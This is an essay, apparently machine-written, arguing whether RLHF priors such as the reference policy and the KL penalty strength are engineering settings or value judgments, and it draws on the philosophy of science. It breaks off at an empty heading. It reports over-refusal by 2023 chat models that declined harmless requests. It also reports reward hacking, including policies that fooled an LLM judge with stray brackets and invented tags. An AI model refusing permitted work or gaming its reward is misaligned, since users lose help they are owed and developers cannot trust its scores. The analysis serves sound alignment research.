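# Priors in AI Alignment Objectives as Value Judgments

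## How priors enter a training objective

A prior is what a learning system assumes before it sees the data, expressed as a probability distribution or as a penalty with the same effect. Developers who train language models to follow human preferences depend on priors because the people they hire can judge only a tiny share of a model's possible answers. AI alignment researchers disagree about whether choosing a prior is an engineering decision or a value judgment.

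Two models trained in the same way on the same human preference data can have different leanings because they started from different models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving two reward models, which are models that score answers for use in training. One developer trained both on the same preference data, but built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Variations of "Love" scored highest on the Gemma-based model and variations of "Freedom" on the Llama-based one. The preference data alone cannot explain this difference, since it was the same for both models.

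### From text prediction to a reward score

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Base models make poor assistants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them.

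Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later work. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for comparisons. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one prompt could yield as many as 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

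A comparison gives an order and no amounts. To get numbers, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

The gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people prefer B to A by 70 to 30, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. Using this formula already means assuming that each answer has one score for everybody, that disagreement is noise around that score, and that choices reveal what people want. Inferring wants from choices is itself a hard problem.

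Adding the same number to every score does not change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The comparisons therefore do not determine where zero lies. OpenAI's team set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the demonstrations written by contractors averaged zero.

The reward model is a language model that developers have converted to produce a score instead of text. They replace the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into words, with one that outputs a single number. The other layers start with the language model's weights. Developers then train the whole network until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. They build a reward model because it can score answers that no person has seen, but this use also causes much of the trouble.

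### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these scores to train the language model further. The model in training is the "policy", a rule π that gives each possible answer y a probability, given a prompt x. If the only aim were a high score, the best policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. So developers subtract a penalty:

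J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the answers the policy gives. In the second, π₀ is the reference policy, a fixed model that the policy pays a price for departing from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that are rare under the reference. The penalty strength β sets the price, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Christian and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse.)

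Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty, most often measured from the instruction-tuned model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) likewise describes the initial fine-tuned model as the near-universal reference point.

The objective has an exact solution, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof. Fix a prompt, and consider moving a little probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, which requires r − β ln(π/π₀) to have the same value for every answer. So ln(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

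π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one solution.

Under this formula, an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. Since the reward appears only as r/β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Bradley-Terry supplies a natural scale, the log odds of a human choice, but developers do not always keep it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), for example, rescaled the rewards to have a variance of one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models.

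Real training only approximates the formula. The algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective, as Fan notes, and they stop when the developer stops them. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments they chose a target distance and varied β to reach it. It is safer to read the formula as a description of the developer's aim than as a prediction of the resulting model.

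### The Bayesian reading

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner revises a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence under that possibility, then rescaling. The RLHF solution has the same form, with the reference policy in place of the prior.

Korbak and colleagues show that the RLHF solution is a Bayesian posterior. They define a yes-or-no event, roughly "this answer meets the standard", which has probability exp(r) for an answer with reward r. (For this to be a probability, r must never be above zero.) If the reference policy π₀ is the prior over answers, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer, given that the event occurred, as π₀ · exp(r)/Z, which is the RLHF solution at β = 1. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the trained model is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. Training by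 RLHF then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be computed directly.

On the Bayesian reading, the reference policy is part of the target. It would be a matter of convenience if the KL penalty served only to keep training stable. Korbak and colleagues separate the modelling problem of defining the distribution one wants from the inference problem of getting a network to produce it. The reference policy and β both appear in the formula for the target, so they belong to modelling, and a bad choice of either is a mistake about what to aim for. Both descriptions of the reference policy are in use, sometimes in the same sentence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as acting as "a language prior and a trust region", where a trust region is a limit on how far an optimiser may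 move.

The analogy with Bayes' rule is imperfect. Because the factor exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observed data, Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayes update. Bayes' rule also has no counterpart to β. Setting β to 0.1 is like counting the same evidence ten times, and Bayes' rule does not determine whether one should. Korbak and colleagues absorb β into the reward and concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

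In this reading, the prior is a distribution over answers. A prior about human wants would be a distribution over possible reward functions, which the standard recipe does not contain, at least not explicitly. It fits a single reward model and treats that model's scores as given.

### A worked example with two answers

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. People prefer B by 70 to 30, and the reward model has learned this exactly, so the reward gap is ln(7/3). The reference policy gives B 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. RLHF multiplies those odds by exp(gap/β).

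At β = 1 the multiplier is 7/3, so the odds of B to A become 7 to 27 and the trained model gives B about 21% of the time. It still gives A in roughly four cases out of five, even though most people rejected A. Training has worked correctly, because this result maximizes the objective. Raising B from its original 10% to 70% would increase the expected reward by 0.51 but add 1.03 to the penalty, for a net loss.

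| Reference policy gives B | β | Multiplier on the odds of B | Trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.33 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.278 | 21 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4,784 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.33 | 70% |

Every row uses the same human data. The model happens to match the vote when β is 0.278, but when β is 0.1 it almost never gives the answer that three in ten people prefer. Researchers call this preference collapse.

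The last row, with an even reference and β at 1, produces an output that matches the vote exactly. It avoids tilting toward either answer, but it isn't fully neutral, because it builds in the view that a model should give answers in proportion to their support. Somebody else might want the model always to give the majority's answer, or to present both. Whether a reference is even also depends on how one counts the answers. If B comes in two wordings and A in one, a reference that is even across the three wordings gives B a starting probability of two-thirds, and at β = 1 the trained model gives B, in one wording or the other, about 82% of the time.

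### Four places where an assumption enters

A developer who follows this recipe has to assume something at four points.

1. The reference policy. Developers have not always used the same kind of model here. Ziegler and colleagues measured the penalty from a language model that had learned only from text, while OpenAI's InstructGPT team measured it from a model that had already learned to imitate its contractors. The choice can carry a good deal of weight. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they describe it as "an important part of the task definition".

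2. The penalty strength, β. It settles how large a majority has to be before it overrides the reference policy. Keep the reference at 10% for B. At β = 1, people must prefer B by 90 to 10 before the trained model gives it even half the time. At β = 0.1, a majority of a little over 55% is enough.

3. The reward model's starting weights. Many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons, and the network's starting point affects which of them training arrives at. The InstructGPT team started from the fine-tuned model, and Ziegler and colleagues from the pretrained one. The "Love" and "Freedom" result is a case of inherited leanings, and how much preference data it takes to remove them is a matter for experiment.

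4. The reward for answers on which there is little or no human feedback. Nobody has to choose this number, but the reward model will produce one.

The fourth point is the least visible, but it is easier to see if the example also includes an answer C that no contractor compared with anything. The reference policy now gives A 89%, B 10% and C 1%, and β is 0.278. If the reward model happens to give C the same score as A, C ends up at about 0.3% and B stays at 70%. If it happens to score C as far above B as B is above A, C becomes the most common answer, at about 60%. The comparisons between A and B are consistent with both outcomes.

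Setting the zero point of the scores, as OpenAI's team did, does not help with this, because a constant that shifts every score cancels out of the solution. The solution depends on how unfamiliar answers score relative to familiar ones. Ziegler and colleagues recognised early the danger that, as the policy moves away from the reference, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. To address this, they kept collecting human comparisons of the policy's new answers during training, which made a difference for summarisation but little for the style tasks. The KL penalty also helps by keeping the policy near text that the reward model has seen, so the first two assumptions partly guard against errors in the fourth.

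Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss function comes from the same solution and still contains both the reference policy and β. Some variants drop the reference policy as well, but the starting model can still act as a prior. Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tended to settle on solutions close to the original model, an effect that does not depend on an explicit penalty.

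On one view, these are engineering settings that developers should choose by testing what makes a model work well, and values enter through the human comparisons and the developer's written rules. On the other view, choosing a setting is a value judgment even when the reasons are technical, because each setting helps determine whose preferences the model follows and how it behaves where nobody has given an opinion.

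## The case that these are engineering choices

Developers added the KL penalty because policies trained without it moved away from the kind of text the reward model had seen and drifted toward answers that it scored too highly. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare word fragments that the policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model inflates their score.

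On the engineering view, the reference policy and β exist to stop this, and developers choose them the way they choose a learning rate (the size of each training step), by trying several options and keeping what works. Lambert explains that the penalty is measured from the starting model because that model "has a style that you would like to stay close to". This is a kind of preference, but a defender of this view would say that it concerns fluent, coherent text and has little to do with morals.

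### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers call the failure reward over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wanted.

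In 2022, researchers at Anthropic measured the effect by splitting a set of comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. As Lambert recounts, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Both halves came from the same dataset, so a difference in what the raters wanted can hardly explain the gap. The policy seems to have learned to exploit measurement error in the first reward model.

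Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is always an approximation. A larger β reduces over-optimisation at any given distance from the reference, though training may take more steps. Practitioners talk of spending a "KL budget". They watch the KL during a run partly because a very large value can mean a bug.

### Choosing the settings by results

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several ways of using the penalty on one task, summarising Reddit posts. They followed a 2023 design in which a "gold" reward model stands in for human opinion, and used that model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They trained an ordinary reward model on those labels, used it to train the policies, and then evaluated the finished policies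 with the gold model.

Some policies had a fixed reference, as is usual. For others, the researchers replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 training steps. They tuned β separately for each method. The table covers two sizes each of the openly available Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models, and gives the share of summaries that the gold model rated above one written by a person.

| Model (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
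|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1 billion) | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The formula for the RLHF solution does not predict this. Each reset multiplies the target by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the target is π₀ · exp(kr/β), up to rescaling. A single run with a fixed reference and a penalty strength of β/k has the same target, so in theory resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering β.

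Ackermann and colleagues tested whether lowering β directly would work as well as the resets. On the smaller Pythia model, no fixed value did. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty each round, to β/2, then β/3 and so on. This schedule beat a constant β but fell short of the resets, even though the two methods have the same target in every round. In one comparison, a run with a constant β of 0.06 and a run with resets at a β of 0.3 received similar scores from the ordinary reward model after 1,200 steps, but the gold model scored the run with resets clearly higher.

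Their explanation is that long training between resets settles the policy in a flat region, where small changes to the network's weights barely alter the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. They then dropped the KL penalty and steered training toward flat regions directly, a method called gradient regularisation. They tested it on a set of general instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge. A 3-billion-parameter model won 26% of its comparisons before reinforcement learning and 44% after training with no safeguard. It won 53% with a fixed reference, 49% with resets and 59% with gradient regularisation. The smallest model gained nothing from training without a safeguard.

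These results fit the engineering view. Nobody could have worked out the best setting from the formula, and on the general instructions the best method used no penalty for moving away from a reference, which suggests that closeness to the reference was a means to an end. But "best" here always means best according to one judge. A search over β picks the value that yields the answers the judge prefers, so the judge's preferences help set β. A defender of the engineering view can accept this and reply that the value judgment lay in choosing the judge.

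### A reference that lacks the behaviour

Developers can test the choice of reference policy in the same way. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* treats the range of answers the reference model can give as a "first-order design choice". The problem it describes comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distilled models take less compute to run, and developers often apply preference training to them, using the distilled model itself as the reference. But distillation tends to keep the larger model's common answers and lose its rare ones.

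Suppose distillation leaves a good answer with a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, a 70 to 30 majority for that answer multiplies its odds by 4,784, which raises its probability to about half of one percent. Even that assumes training finds the answer. A policy that learns from its own samples would almost never produce it, and so would almost never be rewarded for it.

The researchers first tested this on a toy problem, with points on a plane instead of text. They set up eight clusters, chose one as the target and rewarded points near its centre. Then they compared aligning a broad model before distilling it with distilling it first and aligning the result. Across three training algorithms, with 20 random seeds per setting, aligning first gave higher rewards and steadier results. Training the distilled model for longer did not close the gap.

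Aligning first also earned more reward with small language models across three seeds, but the experiment's design weakens this evidence. The broad reference had 360 million parameters and the distilled one had 135 million, so the experiment does not separate the effect of breadth from that of size. The target behaviour was also derived from the broad model itself, so it was within that model's reach from the start.

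On this account, engineers can detect a poor reference by measurement and fix it by changing the order of the steps. They still need somebody to decide which rare behaviours are worth keeping, because losing some of them, such as rare insults, arguably makes a distilled model better.

### Training without the penalty

Most RLHF still uses a KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. These models learn largely from verifiable rewards, such as a program checking whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert explains that developers removed the penalty to let the policy explore further, because training runs had become longer and such rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, and note that Kimi K2's developers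 kept the penalty. The developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how common each practice is.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, whether the penalty helped depended on the reward. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52% accuracy without the penalty and 44% with it. The penalty helped when a small language model judged the answers: a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 37.5% fell to 1.9% without it and rose to 55.5% with it. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw the policy fool the judge with stray brackets and invented tags. They did not tune β for the maths experiments, so a tuned penalty might do better. An engineer would conclude that the penalty should be used wherever a policy can exploit the reward, and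 that elsewhere it may only reduce performance.

Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point, though no developer has chosen how strongly. Lambert describes experiments by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal (2026), who compared reinforcement learning with training on a fixed set of answers. When the models performed equally well on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before. The amount of forgetting closely tracked a model's KL distance from its starting point (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the whole difference between the methods came from the model learning from its own answers.

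Later stages can add other anchors. DeepSeek finished training its R1 reasoning model with a round that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, had a training stage where one model learns to match a group of specialist models. The specialists then serve much of the purpose that a reference policy served before.

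### Values in the specification and the data

Some defenders of the engineering view grant that training a model involves value judgments, but locate them in the developer's written specification and in the preference data. Lambert argues along these lines about several chat models released in 2023 that refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a process on a Linux computer. People blamed "too much RLHF", but Lambert attributes the refusals to the developers' data guidelines, which determined the balance between caution and helpfulness, and partly to the settings in which they deployed the models. The accepted remedy is to change the data.

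*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) makes the claim more broadly. It argues that what alignment means in practice depends less on the details of the optimisation algorithm than on which objectives a developer selects, who selects them, and how the developer gathers data to represent them. The paper examines the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, using ten questions. One question concerns how developers use preference data in fine-tuning, but none covers the reference policy or β.

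Chalkidis does not defend the developers, and one of the survey's findings is a problem for the engineering view. Developers rarely say which objective should win when two conflict. If a specification does not weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in some hard case, and the data there are thin, something else has to determine the model's behaviour. The starting model and β are obvious candidates. A survey of documents also cannot measure how much the optimiser contributes, because it does not vary the optimiser. In the earlier example with two answers, the same human data led to a model that gave B 21% or 99.8% of the time, depending only on β.

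Lambert also notes that models that have already been through a lot of preference training can be much harder to change, and that going back to the base model is often the best way to remove a habit such as over-refusal. The same corrective data can therefore have different effects depending on a model's earlier training.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

A defender could answer that none of this matters if the finished model behaves well. Suppose a developer publishes a specification, tests the model against it, and adjusts β and the data until the model complies. Whether β ended up at 0.05 or 0.1 would then matter little.

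Lambert comes close to this position in discussing OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Such a document lets people compare a model's behavior with its designers' intentions. Lambert finds it more revealing than the lists of principles Anthropic used in its early training, which were only "intermediate training variables". The reference policy and β are intermediate variables in much the same sense.

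Behavioural testing, whatever its merits as a substitute for an audit, has difficulty covering enough situations. Lambert says the hardest part of shaping a model is getting it to behave reliably in a long tail of unusual situations. Testers are most likely to miss those situations, and the priors have the most influence there because human feedback is thinnest. Lambert adds that how much effort developers put into making their models follow their published specifications is a major unknown.

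### What would refute the view

If these settings are purely technical, two settings that do equally well on engineering measures should produce models with the same values, apart from random variation. A clear counterexample would be two models trained on the same preference data with different references or penalties. They would tie on reward, judged quality and standard benchmarks, but lean consistently in different directions on questions where people's values differ. The comparison would need several random seeds for each setting, because runs with the same β can produce different models.

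It would also need both sides to agree on the engineering measures beforehand. Otherwise a defender could answer any counterexample by adding the difference to the measures and then tuning to remove it. That is sensible engineering, but somebody would have to decide which of the two leanings to treat as the fault.

Such cases are mathematically possible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards, which are used in much reasoning training. If more than one answer passes, infinitely many policies earn a perfect score, from one that always gives the same correct answer to one that gives every correct answer equally often. A KL penalty can separate these equally scored policies because it favours the one closest to the base model.

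In Dymetman's toy example, a base model has five possible answers and gives the three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18% of the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy under the penalised objective approaches one that gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time, in the same proportions as the base model. A base model with different proportions would lead to a different policy with the same perfect score.

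When the answers are proofs of a theorem, this may affect only their variety. Dymetman argues that real networks cannot match the ideal target, and that lowering β then pushes them toward a few correct answers. This fits evidence that such training raises accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Engineers can detect that loss by sampling more answers.

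Other checks, however, leave room for disagreement. A program that tested only whether an essay on immigration was accurate and well sourced would pass essays on both sides. The base model's leaning could then determine which side the trained model usually took, and the pass rate would not show it.

Experiments can test whether this happens enough to matter. The "Love" and "Freedom" reward models would be an example if they also scored equally well on ordinary tests. Ackermann and colleagues have done half of the experiment for policies. With a fixed reference, their larger Qwen model won 82.5% of its comparisons, nearly the same as the 82.0% it won with resets. They did not report whether the two sets of summaries differed in what they emphasised or left out.

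## The case that choosing a prior is a value judgment

A developer who picks β by experiment still has to decide which errors matter most and when the results are good enough. Philosophers of science have debated since at least the 1950s whether scientists can make such decisions without relying on ethical values. More recently, some have extended the debate to machine learning.

The dispute is over the value-free ideal, the principle that only epistemic values should affect how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, concern truth and understanding. The ideal allows ethics to influence other parts of science, such as the choice of what to study. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces its modern form to philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. Brown, in *For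 Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among specialists against the ideal, although new defences of it appear regularly.

### How strong is strong enough

The classic argument against the value-free ideal is Rudner's (1953) *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner begins by dismissing weaker arguments, such as that scientists choose their problems for human reasons and bring their biases into the laboratory. A defender of the ideal can accept both points and answer that scientists choose their problems before the science starts and that bias is a fault to correct.

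Rudner's own argument starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Accepting the drug hypothesis requires much stronger evidence for an ethical reason, which is that an error could kill somebody. Philosophers now call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

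The stakes determine how likely a vaccine must be to be safe before giving it is worthwhile. Suppose that giving a patient a safe vaccine has a value of 1, giving a contaminated one has a value of −99, and giving none has a value of 0. If the vaccine is safe with probability p, giving it has an expected value of p − 99(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 99%. If giving a contaminated vaccine had a value of −9 instead, the threshold would fall to 90%.

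Rudner is especially concerned about judgments that scientists make without noticing, and does not claim that they consciously weigh harms every time they accept a hypothesis. Statisticians commonly used error thresholds of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and Rudner quotes the remark in a textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about them. A scientist who uses 5% because everybody else does has still accepted a particular risk of error.

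The penalty strength raises a similar question. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the majority needed for the trained model to give B half the time falls from 90% at β = 1 to 75% at β = 0.5. Whoever sets β decides how large a majority is enough. The parallel is loose, because the size of a majority does not measure the strength of the evidence.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable each one is, leaving the decisions to people who know what is at stake.

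Jeffrey considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose its probability is 95%, and the two thresholds above apply to the child and the monkey. Then the vet should use the vaccine, but the doctor should not. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will mislead one of them. Choosing the strictest threshold does not help, because it would be too strict for every less dangerous use.

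The standard objective applies the same penalty strength, β, to every prompt. Given the same starting odds, a majority large enough to change a limerick is therefore also large enough to change advice about a drug dose, which makes it difficult to choose a single β.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and needs strong enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but admitted to "great difficulties" with the proposal. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where Maxwell's equations appear in textbooks without a probability attached.

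The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make the probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, a matter of logic. To do this, he had to choose a function relating the evidence to the hypothesis, which serves much the same purpose as a prior. Jeffrey notes in a footnote that Carnap called this choice a practical decision, and Jeffrey saw that Rudner's difficulty might arise again in making it.

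Some recent defenders of Jeffrey reply that the regress of probabilities about probabilities stops in practice, because scientists follow a standard statistical procedure, report the result, and rarely need to assign a probability to the procedure's last step. They also say that uncertainty from earlier steps adds up in the final figure. Brown objects that this confuses uncertainty with inductive risk. Probabilities can be combined, but errors at different steps may cause quite different kinds of harm. Brown also points out that a heavily qualified report may be useless to the person who has to act on it.

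Steele (2012) makes a related argument in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. Scientists who advise governments have to convert their beliefs into a form policymakers can use, and Steele argues that this conversion itself involves value judgments.

### Choices made along the way

In 2000, Douglas extended Rudner's argument from the final verdict to the choices of method before it. Suppose researchers are testing whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, and some of the tumours are hard to classify. If they count the doubtful ones as malignant, they are less likely to wrongly declare the chemical safe, but more likely to wrongly declare it dangerous. If they can't tell which approach is more accurate, and one error would clearly be worse than the other, Douglas thinks they may choose the approach that makes the worse error less likely.

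A developer's choice between two starting models can also meet Douglas's conditions. One model might tend to refuse harmless requests and the other to answer dangerous ones, and the available tests might not show which would produce the better assistant.

Jeffrey's defenders can reply that in the tumour case, a careful Bayesian would calculate the probability that the chemical is dangerous given both the tumour counts and the way the researchers classified doubtful cases, which would correct for any tilt. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, argue that scientists often can't make such corrections. Ideally, scientists would calculate P(H | e, B), where H is a hypothesis, e is the new evidence and B is everything they already know about the subject. This is impossible for something as complicated as the atmosphere, so they substitute a computer model for much of B and calculate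 P(H | e, B′) instead.

Every model simplifies, and its builders tolerate some distortions more readily than others, depending on what they most need to get right. A national weather service will usually care more about rain at home than about the weather in Antarctica. With different priorities, it would have built a somewhat different model and got somewhat different probabilities from the same knowledge. Later modellers build on this work and often leave it unchanged, because modelling one process more accurately can remove an error that had been cancelling out another. Eventually nobody may be able to list all the distortions or work out their effects.

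Parker and Winsberg distinguish this from wishful thinking. A German agency that gives priority to German rainfall does not push the forecast for Hamburg toward rain or sunshine, but its choice can still leave some people worse off. African countries may get poorer warnings of floods and droughts when they depend on forecasts from American and European models in which their rainfall is a low priority.

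Agreement between several models is only weakly reassuring, because their builders may have shared the same priorities. Those priorities have somewhat less effect on vaguer conclusions. In one emissions scenario, all the projections available to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed more than 2°C of warming by 2100, and the panel called this "likely", meaning a probability above 66%. Parker and Winsberg think the panel would probably have chosen the same word if only 96% of the projections had shown it.

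A language model used as a reference policy has a similar history. Its developers decided what text to collect, what to filter out and which abilities to test. Another team that builds on the model inherits the effects of those decisions, usually without a full list of them. A reward model can favour "Love" or "Freedom" even if nobody at Google or Meta wanted it to. The analogy is limited, however, because Parker and Winsberg write about estimates that somebody with unlimited computing power could improve, and it is not obvious that a reference policy is an estimate of anything.

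### An ideal reasoner

If people have to make ethical judgments only because of human limitations, a perfect reasoner would not have to make them. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, imagines a scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science first. In deciding whether to use a certain model in a study, this scientist gives a weight of T to the scientific benefits and 1 − T to all other benefits. Nothing prevents the scientist from setting T to 1, which gives the other benefits no weight, so Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force anyone to make ethical judgments.

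One objection is that the probabilities may already depend on values. The probability that a climate model will give trustworthy estimates of climate impacts depends on what counts as an impact, and so on which things are worth protecting. Dressel accepts this but replies that once somebody has defined "impact", the scientist can estimate the probability without any further ethical judgment.

That reply helps the engineering view only if someone has settled the equivalent question in RLHF, which is what the trained model should be like, before the engineers start work. Under Korbak and colleagues' distinction between defining a target and reaching it, the reference policy and β are part of the definition. An engineer who chooses them is therefore still deciding what the model should be like, while Dressel's scientist takes the equivalent question as settled.

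Dressel also argues that the ideal scientist *should* sometimes use ethical values. When two options promise equal scientific benefits, choosing the one with better consequences for everyone else sacrifices no scientific benefit, and tossing a coin instead would be blameworthy. Exact ties may be unusual, but near ties are common in young fields and wherever the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. When the options are not tied, the ideal scientist chooses the scientifically better one, though Dressel allows that real scientists may have reasons to do otherwise.

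In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen model did almost equally well with a fixed reference and with resets, which is close to such a tie. If the two versions treated some group of people differently, Dressel's reasoning implies that the developer should choose between them on that basis.

### From science to learning algorithms

Machine learning programs also draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, bases an argument on the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning without assumptions. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose a program has to label three emails as spam or not spam and has seen the correct labels for two. If every way of labelling the three is equally likely, the third is spam half the time whatever the first two were, so no method of guessing beats a coin toss. To do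 better, the program needs some assumption about how the emails are related.

Dotan infers that predictive accuracy alone cannot favour one theory over another. Dotan then argues that other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, can't do so either, because the usual reason for trusting them is that they lead to accurate predictions. Something else must therefore guide the choice, and Dotan proposes non-epistemic values as the natural candidate.

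Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, objects to the last step. The strongest form of the theorem assumes that all possible learning situations are equally likely, which amounts to assuming a world where nothing can be learned. Weaker forms show that a learner needs assumptions, but those can be beliefs about the subject. A chemist who thinks that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of a salt from a few samples. Sceptics may doubt that anyone can ultimately justify such a belief, but appealing to ethical values would not justify it either.

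The unrated answer C in the earlier example is a small case of the same problem. A developer could fill the gap with a belief, for instance that people will probably dislike C because they disliked similar answers. But a developer might instead give C a low score for the ethical reason that a bad answer of that kind would do serious harm, whatever people are likely to think of it.

Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter the design of a learning algorithm as well as its data and uses, partly because epistemic values can't be cleanly separated from other values. An engineer who prefers a simple method has to justify preferring simplicity in this case, probably by referring to what the program is for. Johnson also describes a sleeping drug that was approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women ended up taking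 doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard made the analysis simpler, which is apparently an epistemic value, but it also reflected an existing social inequality.

Sterkenburg thinks Johnson's argument is too hasty, since engineers do have epistemic reasons for many of their choices, but agrees that other reasons always play a part. Statisticians, for example, often choose a prior partly because it keeps the calculations manageable. Sterkenburg also separates stating a learning problem from solving it. Stating the problem includes deciding what a program should produce and how to score its mistakes, which comes before the question of how to generalise from the data. The KL penalty is part of the score, so it belongs mostly to stating the problem.

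### Three things called a prior

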